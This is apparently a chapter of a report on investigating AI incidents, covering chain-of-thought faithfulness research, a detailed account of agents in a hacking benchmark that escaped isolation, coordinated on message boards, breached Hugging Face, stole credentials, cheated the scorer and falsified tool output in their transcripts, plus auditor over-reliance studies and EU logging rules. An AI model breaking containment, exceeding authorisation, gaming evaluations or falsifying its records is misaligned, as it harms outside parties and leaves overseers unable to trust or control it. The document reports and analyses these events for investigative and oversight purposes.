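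*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a stricter test. The researchers inserted a reason for leaving out a particular item into a model's chain of thought, then asked the model why the item was missing from its list. They counted an answer as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason as the model's own. Across 30,000 answers, the models generally did not disclose the influence, as the title indicates.

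Anthropic's interpretability team also compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it had added 36 and 59 with an attribution graph of its internal computation. The explanation gave the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. The graph showed two parallel calculations, one estimating the size of the answer and one working out its last digit. The model had probably learned the explanation from textbooks, separately from how it learned to add.

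There is some evidence that models have a limited ability to report their internal states. In 2025 Anthropic's Jack Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept, such as a word in capital letters, to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and false alarms were rare. The model is unlikely to have inferred the concept from its own text, because the text contained no clue to it.

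In another of his experiments, Lindsey put an unrelated word into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually said the word was an accident. When he also added the word's pattern to the activations from before the reply, the model more often said it had meant to write the word and gave a reason. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, but the reason was made up.

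Self-explanations can also help to predict what a model will do next, as Mayne and colleagues found in a study of 18 leading models, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (cited by Davies and Bearman). An investigator can test these predictions even if the explanation doesn't describe how the model produced the original action.

### Motive, cause or lead

A model's explanation after an incident can guide an investigation, but it doesn't establish why the model acted. The model may no longer have its original reasoning in context, the provider may have updated the model since then, and the investigator's question may suggest the answer. Reasoning the model wrote before acting is better evidence, but investigators still need to replay the incident to show that the reasoning caused the action.

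Suppose the assistant in the advisory example gives two reasons for the transaction in its raw reasoning: the client wanted a steady income, and a product note told it to invest without waiting for approval. The firm can change each one separately and replay the incident. Using invented figures, suppose the harmful action occurs in 31 per cent of replays with nothing changed, 30 per cent when the client wants something else, and 2 per cent when the note is removed. The replays confirm that the note was a but-for cause but provide no evidence that the client's wishes were, although the model gave both as reasons.

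If the model's reasoning never mentions the note, that is weak evidence that the note was harmless. In the hint experiments, models often didn't mention the hint, especially when it arrived through a tool. A specific mention is more useful because the firm then knows what to remove first.

Motive is harder to establish than cause. The best evidence is raw text that sets out a plan before the model acts, followed by logged actions that match the plan. If the assistant wrote that it would split a payment to stay below an approval limit, and the payment ledger shows two payments just below the limit, the firm can report good evidence of a plan to avoid the control without claiming that the model wanted anything. A harmless-sounding motive deserves more suspicion, because a model can justify an action with reasons that don't affect whether it acts, as Mythos 5 did.

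If the firm has only the assistant's later explanation, it can test how stable that explanation is by asking the same neutral question in 50 fresh copies of the recorded conversation. If the assistant blames the client's instructions in 20 copies, blames a software error in 20 and apologises for panicking in 10, the incident report should not give any one of these answers as the reason. If it blames the product note in all 50, the firm still has to replay the incident without the note to check whether the note affected what the assistant did.

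## The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents on tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and some reached the internet. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems and copied credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products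 because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

OpenAI published a report on the incident on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, came out the same day. The reports are 37 and 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They agree on most of what the agents did but differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face.

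### Who held which evidence

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system. No one connected that system with OpenAI until four days later. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking about its own data.

On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate an ExploitGym run, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Because the two companies recorded the same details independently, the link between the agents and the breach is much better supported than any conclusion about motive.

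| Party | Evidence it held | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Records of its own servers, from which it reconstructed about 17,600 actions | The agents' instructions and reasoning |
| OpenAI | Transcripts, training runs and infrastructure records | Hugging Face's records, except what Hugging Face shared |
| METR and Redwood Research | More than 70,000 messages and files from the board, about 1,300 transcripts with raw chain of thought, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | The main model, the training runs and direct access to OpenAI's systems |

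Hugging Face drew some conclusions about the agents' intentions from its server records alone. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 actions failed and that every destructive command sent to Hugging Face's cloud services used a setting that simulates the command without carrying it out. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune treated this as support for OpenAI's earlier statement that the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the evaluation.

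The simulated commands are good evidence that the agents avoided doing damage. They are weaker evidence of motive, because an intruder who wanted to quietly find out what a stolen credential allowed would simulate commands too.

### OpenAI's explanation of the cause

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that keep working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their assignments. Its evidence includes correlations and experiments, but only the experiments test what would have happened otherwise.

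Across many attempts, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Some of that gap may be due to running time. An agent that solves its task can submit the answer and stop, while an agent with an impossible task keeps running and has longer to find the board. In some cases, though, the transcripts support a more direct connection. Wijk and colleagues found that the agent that started the main board first concluded that nobody could solve its task as intended, then posted a request for ideas. Another agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its assignment, but added: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

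The number of impossible tasks is also uncertain. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken through the intended flaw. OpenAI's 22 per cent counts tasks without any correct answer, so it may leave out impossible tasks that some model answered by cheating. OpenAI reported no test of the effect of impossible tasks. It could run one by replacing them with solvable tasks, or by letting agents report that a task is broken, and then comparing how many look for a way out.

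The evidence on reasoning effort comes closer to an experiment. OpenAI set how much reasoning different agents could do, and those with more were more likely to join the board. The difference is an effect of the setting if OpenAI gave each setting the same mix of models and tasks, but its report doesn't establish that it did. The result also doesn't show whether the agents that joined were more persistent or just had more time, although that distinction may not matter much to a company deciding how long to let agents run.

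OpenAI searched past training runs for similar behaviour, using monitors that read the models' reasoning. Cheating became more common over the runs that contributed to the incident. In one run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat in that run, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply.

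Those are correlations over time, and many other things change as a model trains. OpenAI does have direct evidence of how the model could have learned the behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. OpenAI also believes that agents began improvising ways to communicate because they had been trained with an official tool for working together, but this remains a hypothesis. OpenAI could test either explanation by training a version of the model without the rewarded cheating or without the tool, but this would be expensive.

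OpenAI's clearest intervention was to run ExploitGym again with the software and system prompt it uses in its products. In what it calls preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall to less than one per cent of its level under the simpler research prompts. A drop that large is hard to explain by chance if the baseline was reasonably high, but OpenAI gave neither the rates nor the number of runs. It also changed the prompt and the surrounding software together, so the result can't show which mattered.

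The configuration is also unclear. One passage of the report attributes the drop to ChatGPT's production settings, and another attributes it to those of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. OpenAI does not name the model it tested. It had stopped all use of the research model behind most of the attack by 25 July, so the result may come from a different model.

Even with the right model, a result for single agents might not carry over to a group. If only one in a hundred of 700 agents took part, that would still be seven agents, and one determined agent in a group could do a lot of harm. In July, a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for all the others. With so few taking part, though, there might have been no board to post them on.

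OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen, on some of the recorded runs. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Because the runs were already recorded, this tests only detection and doesn't show what the agents would have done after being blocked. They had spent days looking for ways around obstacles and might well have tried something else.

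### What OpenAI's staff knew beforehand

People's decisions were among the causes. On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using an internal server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had made the server fail, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, repaired it and started a fresh copy. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new message board the next day.

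OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not know about the board at that point or understand its significance. It accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Stopping ExploitGym in June would probably have prevented the July breach, so the decision to let it run is what accident investigators call a contributing factor. An auditor can establish that from alerts and timelines without determining the models' motives.

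OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That page might not have prevented the breach, because an alert did reach people in June and they let the run continue. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

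OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the answers to the evaluation. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program would decide whether they had passed.

Their explanation depends on the agents' mistaken belief about how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct secret string for any task. But the ExploitGym paper had led them to believe that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the string and passed. A commenter on the report's LessWrong page, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, pointed out that the benchmark's public code does include the check, which makes the agents' mistake reasonable.

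Even if the agents already had the answers, many still wanted a solution that looked legitimate, or records of how other agents had approached the same task, which gave them a reason to attack. To measure the agents' motives, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and label every reason they gave. Seeking information about the scorer, or access to it, was a stated reason in 97 transcripts, and seeking solutions or other agents' records was one in 89, so at least 86 of the 100 agents gave both reasons.

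The disagreement is about which motive was the main one. The AI analysts judged it to be the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail. They note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's record to see how the scorer had treated it. Many agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful to share. In 21 transcripts, the reasons included a wish to help other agents.

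Both reports describe agents trying to pass a test by cheating, and OpenAI also found agents trying to make the evaluator believe that they had solved their tasks properly. This difference affects the choice of fix. A company that thinks its agents were trying to get the answers will try to keep answers out of reach, while one that thinks they were trying to fool the evaluator might tell agents truthfully how it will score them.

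The agents copied private files from CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym, but this does not settle the question because the files could have been useful for either purpose. Investigators could learn more from what the agents searched for inside the files and what led them to stop. One important coordinator seems to have dropped the attack after its helpers found no connection between Hugging Face's systems and the software in their own tasks. That suggests a third aim, to change the test's target so that it became solvable.

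A replay could separate the motives better. Investigators would copy the situation just before the attack into a simulation and run four versions. In the first, agents would receive the scorer's full code. In the second, they would learn that Hugging Face held no solutions to their tasks. The third would give them both pieces of information, and the fourth neither. If the code alone stopped most of the attacks, that would support Wijk and colleagues. If the attacks stopped only when agents also learned that there were no solutions to find, OpenAI's account would be more plausible. Removing only one motive might change little, because most agents gave both.

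Such a test would need the research model, which Wijk and colleagues could not query. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not query it either, because the company had deactivated, encrypted and restricted it after the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents.

The transcripts are more conclusive about another possible explanation, that the agents thought they had permission. Wijk and colleagues sampled 10 to 30 transcripts and often found agents writing that the activity was outside their task, but found none concluding that the attack was an intended part of it. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A search of the whole set found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the group, and none that did so. In AISI's incident the same month,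 by contrast, Mythos 5 reasoned about real people as if they were characters in an exercise.

### How reliable the records are

All of these conclusions about motive depend on the transcripts, and some agents had tampered with theirs. Agents expected the scorer to read their records, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found false tool output, meaning a result that the recorded command did not produce, in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent of the set. Every case they found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones, and they know that their search missed some.

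OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true if the monitors read a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators. But Wijk and colleagues thought that a scoring model would probably have used a transcript like theirs, and neither report establishes which record the monitors read. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. An auditor should ask OpenAI which log its monitors read, and compare some of the 96 altered entries with that log.

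Investigators could also use Hugging Face's server records to check the transcripts, since those records come from outside OpenAI's systems. They could check each against the other, as Zhao proposed for an agent's log and an outside record. This works only for actions that reached Hugging Face, and only if the intrusion did not alter or delete its records.

A search found no evidence that the agents tried to manipulate their own chain of thought to fool the scorer, apparently because they expected the scorer to read only their actions. This makes their reasoning more useful here than that of a model that expected someone to read it, though it may still leave out what influenced them.

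Missing data was a bigger problem at first. OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators tried to trace a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them, they found that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated the coverage at roughly 30 per cent. It then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search for use of the board, some of which were already in the first set. The investigators could now trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to a likely author. They estimate that the final set covers a bit over 90 per cent of activity on the board.

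Wijk and colleagues discovered that agents had successfully falsified tool output only after they had the larger set of transcripts. A report based on the first selection would have missed this, even though, as far as they could tell, nobody had deliberately withheld a transcript.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which an investigator needs to establish that one event led to another. Wijk and colleagues estimated these times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 checks, the typical error was 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Most of the checks were in parts of the transcripts with many clock readings, so estimates near the beginning or end of a transcript are less reliable.

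### AI agents as investigators

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, and most were far too long for three people to read in six days. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and used about $400,000 in computing credits. Wijk and colleagues call these agents "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

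The choice of model made this worse. The analysts ran mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The first analyst did not make the deception clear. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because other agents on the board had approved the change.

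Wijk and colleagues found no case of an analyst lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed one. They expect that the summaries may be too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception, and may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The figures on motive come from the same analysts, so the 60 and 30 per cent are best read as a rough ranking. A sensible check would be for people to label a random sample of the 100 transcripts without seeing the AI's labels, and for a model from another developer to label all of them.

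People could not have carried out such an investigation in the time available without AI. They could have read a small sample carefully, but they would have struggled to trace a message from the agent that wrote it to the hundreds that acted on it.

### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days at the end of July, then asked them back twice in August. The investigators took no payment apart from free computing credits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost every transcript they read dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour, including one OpenAI had requested about whether the benchmark had contributed.

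The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The outside report supports OpenAI's account of the impossible tasks, but because of these exclusions it does not independently check the training trends, the hundredfold drop or the decision to keep ExploitGym running. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but it does not say which findings.

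OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased the rest. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the text. Readers cannot verify this, but most redacted reports don't offer even that assurance.

Critics on the report's LessWrong page objected to almost all of these terms. One said that the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and that the investigators had no access to the main model and had relied on a model involved in the attack. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse access next time. This commenter praised the investigators' work and wanted AI companies to give investigators the same access and editorial freedom that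 US transport accident investigators have, with a law requiring it if necessary.

A third critic thought the period investigated began too late. Agents were already coordinating on 26 June, the first day in scope, so the text that first led them to coordinate might date from before then. Someone replied on the page that root causes were out of scope. The critic answered that a study of the agents' behaviour should still have covered its immediate cause, the text the agents had in front of them.

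That objection is partly right. OpenAI says that replacing the server on 6 July erased the earlier messages. The transcripts show an agent setting up the main July board without knowing about any other, so the investigators did see how that board began. But according to OpenAI, some of the July agents ran on a model whose training overlapped with the earlier board. If the model had already learned to look for other agents, the July transcripts would show the habit but not where it came from.

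The investigators had anticipated some of the criticism. They wrote in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and they credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and supplying more data on request. Platformer also said in OpenAI's favour that no US rule required the company to publish so much detail.

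METR had publicly asked for more than these terms shortly before it agreed to them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had recorded 44 incidents in which major developers' agents defied their users, escaped from tests or fabricated results. It called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access that lets them run the models involved and analyse their training data. For the Hugging Face attack, outsiders could then repeat OpenAI's test of its production settings on the research model, which OpenAI still has in restricted storage, and run the replays that could distinguish between the two motives.

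## How auditors and analysts read explanations

An explanation is useful to an auditor only if it helps them tell right conclusions from wrong ones. Researchers usually test this by showing people a model's advice with or without an explanation, then measuring how often they decide correctly, how long they take and how confident they feel. The main worry is over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice. An explanation can make this worse if it raises people's confidence more than their accuracy.

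### Earlier studies

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) built six common problems into a dataset and model, then asked 11 data scientists to examine them with an interpretability tool. On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the tool's charts at 5.6 out of 7. For one problem, the researchers changed the ages of some high earners to 38, which produced a spike at that age. One participant saw the spike and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

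In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, some saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. They had less confidence in the model than people who saw the correct charts, but rated it about as ready for use and were no more likely to voice suspicions.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested 3,800 laypeople, who estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some could see how the model calculated each price and others saw only the result, but the model's prices were the same for both groups. Seeing a simple calculation made people better at predicting what price the model would give. It did not make them more likely to follow good predictions, and people who saw the calculation were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual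 flats, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This disadvantage essentially disappeared when the researchers added a note saying that a flat was unusual, so the calculation had probably distracted people from the flat itself.

### Security and fraud analysts

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of whether reviewers' confidence exceeds their accuracy. Researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto had 37 people, only five of them professional fraud analysts, carry out 3,735 case reviews. The reviewers decided whether cases, including card payments and loan applications, were a risk. They always saw the model's risk score, and in most reviews they also saw an explanation based on one of eight versions of Shapley values.

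None of the eight explanations measurably improved accuracy. Compared with no explanation, the odds ratios for a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19, where 1 means no effect, and chance could account for all of them. Typical reviews took the same time or up to 16 per cent longer. The odds ratios for confidence were all above 1, and three were between about 1.5 and 1.6. If reviewers made half of their decisions with strong confidence without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.55 would raise that share to about 61 per cent.

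The study is too small to rule out a modest effect on accuracy, and its five professionals are too few to show how they differ from other people. But it supports the suspicion that explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found that standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which explanations people considered clear, so an auditor who finds an explanation clear has learned little about whether it is faithful.

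*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four styles of explanation for security alerts. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each sorted 16 simulated alerts, four for each style, into real threats, harmless anomalies and false alarms. A counterfactual explanation, for example, might be that the alert would have had lower priority if the sender's address had not been on a list of known threats. Some counterfactual explanations came with sliders for testing other values.

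| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Stated trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Confidence bar with optional detail | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

In this study, trust and accuracy rose together. Written reasons were the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Everyone received some kind of explanation, so the results cannot show whether any style was better than none. The trust scores come from a questionnaire, so they also cannot show whether people trusted the advice more when it was right. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the design recommendations as preliminary because the sample was small.

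Security teams are adopting these tools faster than researchers are testing them. Practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) worried more about over-reliance than about invented facts. They feared that a model would mark a real attack as harmless and nobody would check. The paper proposes an experiment in which junior and senior analysts sort alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model. *PROVEX* (2025) has "Enhancing SOC Analyst Trust" in its title (a SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches for attacks), but leaves a study with analysts to future work. According to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), there is little experimental evidence on how trust signals affect analysts' decisions.

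### Auditors

Outside auditors usually have to judge tests that somebody else designed, which may make them less sceptical. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes an experiment in which 173 audit practitioners read a scenario where a data test had found a possible sign of fraud. Among those told they had developed the test themselves, 54 per cent wanted more work done and took the matter to their boss or the company's management. Among those told they had inherited it, 26 per cent wanted more work done. The figure was 34 per cent when a memo explained how the inherited test had been developed.

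*Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (2026) attributes the difference to a weaker sense of ownership and reports that the memo reduces the difference. But if the three groups were about the same size, the memo's eight-point improvement amounts to roughly five people, which could easily be chance. The 28-point gap between developing and inheriting a test is much stronger evidence.

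Describing a method in more detail can also change how far auditors rely on it. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, gave 98 audit managers evidence that a client had set aside $28 million too little for insurance claims. The evidence came from either a human specialist or an AI system, with a brief or detailed account of the method. With the brief account, managers relied less on the AI system than on the human. More detail increased their reliance on the AI system and reduced their reliance on the human, until the two were about equal. The experiment measured reliance by the size of the correction each manager proposed, so it does not show whether the detail improved their judgement. A firm could make a weak attribution score more convincing just by describing the software in more detail.

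Auditors can also rely on AI too little. Gies Business (2026), the University of Illinois business school, reports on research into auditors who feel their AI skills are inadequate and defensively discount good AI-supported advice. An experiment that measures only how often people agree with a model can't distinguish this defensiveness from healthy scepticism.

Some evaluations treat confidence as a benefit in itself. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026) presents a SHAP tool for internal auditors and concludes from an expert evaluation that the tool improved their confidence and documentation. The accuracy figures in its conclusion measure how well the software detects unusual transactions, not whether auditors made better decisions.

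Auditors and analysts increasingly receive explanations as finished reports written by a model. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 people to look for failures in AI shopping assistants, with and without help from other AI agents. Their attacks succeeded 14.2 per cent of the time with help and 4.0 per cent without it. But they often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change. This may be over-reliance, or some drafts may have needed no changes.

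Accepting a draft unchanged would be risky for real incidents. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) summarises a study by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real security incidents. Fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or got facts wrong, while summaries that analysts wrote with a model could save effort and read better. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had similar trouble with their AI analysts.

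None of the participants in these experiments were regulators, and none judged an explanation of why a language model had caused a particular incident, so the results apply to incident reports only by analogy.

### When an explanation helps

The best counter-evidence comes from a task in which people could check the explanation by eye. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) describes an experiment in which workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 assessments of products. Some saw only the AI's verdict, and others also saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced it. The workers who saw heatmaps performed better. A worker can look at the highlighted area and see whether there is a defect, but a fraud reviewer who learns that the amount raised a payment's risk score still doesn't know whether the payment was fraudulent.

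Reviewers in the Feedzai study could look up the raw values for every case, but the explanations still didn't make them more accurate. Raw records probably help most when they could contradict the explanation. For example, if a firm says that a product note caused the unauthorised transaction, the auditor can check whether the assistant retrieved the note before or after it called the payment tool. The four practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed similarly asked for records of what had been tested and for attacks that they could repeat after a fix.

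Making a judgement before seeing the explanation may also help. In one of the flat-pricing experiments, people first estimated the price without the model, and those who then saw its calculation corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. An auditor could likewise read the trace and write down the likely causes before opening the firm's report.

An error rate is useful only if it applies to the case at hand. Before the test in the first flat-pricing experiment, participants saw the model's predictions beside the real prices of ten flats. This gave them a fair idea of its usual errors but didn't prepare them for the unusual flats. Security incidents are unusual, so a method's average accuracy on ordinary text may be a poor guide to how well it works on an attack.

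Average accuracy can also hide over-reliance. In an invented example, auditors accept 85 per cent of right findings and 50 per cent of wrong ones, and a persuasive explanation raises these rates to 95 and 60 per cent. If 80 per cent of the findings are right, the auditors' accuracy rises from 78 to 84 per cent, even though they catch fewer mistakes. If only half are right, their accuracy stays at 67.5 per cent. Researchers should therefore report results for right and wrong findings separately.

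It should also record what people do, because their actions may contradict the trust they report. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software engineers reported the most trust in the tool that gave the fullest explanations, but they also rejected more of its recommendations. The researchers had checked the recommendations for accuracy beforehand, so many of those rejections were probably mistakes.

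Some people would rather not see an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers using an AI's predictions of who would repay. Some explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers. When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. A firm that profits from its assistant has a similar reason to avoid examining it closely, which is one argument for letting the auditor choose the tests.

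### Grading a finding by confidence

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose that an incident report grade each claim separately, according to the access to the model that supports it. A report based on the weights and training data can make stronger causal claims if it explains its methods and their limits to a non-specialist. One based on logs and settings should name the parts of the model that were unavailable and not imply more about the cause than the evidence supports. One based only on inputs and outputs should describe behaviour and state the uncertainty explicitly. The high, medium and low confidence levels in the advisory example follow this scheme.

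The paper calls its workflow "a first scaffold, not a validated standard" because nobody has evaluated it on a collection of real investigations. It also notes that the field has no agreed vocabulary for expressing uncertainty in such investigations.

Grading each claim separately is clearly better than giving a whole report one grade, but access to the model is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. It would be better to grade each claim by the test behind it and state the access separately. A provider with the weights may have run only an attribution method, while a firm with only logs may have replayed the incident 400 times. The firm would then have better evidence about whether a document mattered. Saved transcripts can also show with high confidence that the assistant recommended the fraudulent product, even if the model has since changed and nobody can establish why it made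 the recommendation.

### Two versions of one finding

Suppose the firm in the advisory example has to explain the unauthorised transaction. All details and figures in both versions are invented. The first relies on an attribution score:

> The root cause of the unauthorised transaction was a corrupted product note. Explainability software gave the note an attribution score of 0.81, far higher than any other document's. The assistant trusted the note and decided to ignore the approval rules. We have deleted the note, which eliminates the risk of a repeat.

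The score shows only that the software ranked the note first. The paragraph presents the note as the root cause, adds a motive that nobody tested and treats deleting the note as a fix. The figure of 0.81 looks precise, but the reader doesn't know what it measures or how often the method is wrong.

The second version uses the rates from the worked example of replays:

> The payment ledger shows a transfer on 3 June, and the permission server has no approval for it. The trace shows that the assistant had earlier retrieved a product note containing an instruction to invest without waiting for approval. The note's hash does not match the approved copy. An attribution method ranked the note first among 50 documents, so we tested the note's effect. At our request, the provider replayed the recorded context on the model version used that day, with a dummy payment system. The assistant attempted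 an unapproved transfer in 62 of 200 runs with the note and 4 of 200 without it. On the base model, before fine-tuning, the figures were 6 and 2. We conclude with high confidence that the note was a but-for cause of the transfer and that its effect depended on the fine-tuning. We do not know who altered the note, because our record of edits begins on 10 June. The provider did not show us the fine-tuning examples, so we cannot say whether anyone poisoned them. We have deleted the note but have not tested whether other documents could have the same effect, or whether the note also explains the earlier steering of clients.

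This version presents what the records show, then the test and its results, and then the conclusion. It gives the attribution score as the reason for running the test. An auditor can compare the ledger with the trace, ask for the 400 replays on the deployed model, or press the provider for the fine-tuning examples.

The second version is also longer and more detailed, and the experiment with audit managers suggests that detail alone might make it more persuasive. Researchers could test this by giving auditors reports in both styles, half of which name a cause known to be wrong, and counting how many of the wrong reports they reject.

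## What regulators require in records and incident reports

A firm may have to satisfy several authorities after a single incident. Some rules require a record of events, such as logs, others require an account of the cause, and a few give the person affected a right to an explanation. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. This category includes the large language models behind most AI assistants. US states have since begun to follow, but several of the most relevant duties, including the EU's logging rules, do not yet apply as of December 2026.

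### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or control the safety of a machine. Under the Act, a "provider" is the company that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses one in its work. The firm in the advisory example could legally be the provider of its assistant if it had the system built to order and runs it under its own name. The company that holds the weights would then be the provider of a general-purpose model, with different duties.

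Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the times of each use and the input that led to a match. Providers of other systems decide what to log based on the system's purpose, so they could plausibly comply without logging the full context the model received.

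Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep whichever of these logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, sets a different period. Six months of logs would cover the weeks of steering in the advisory example, but not an edit someone made to a document a year earlier.

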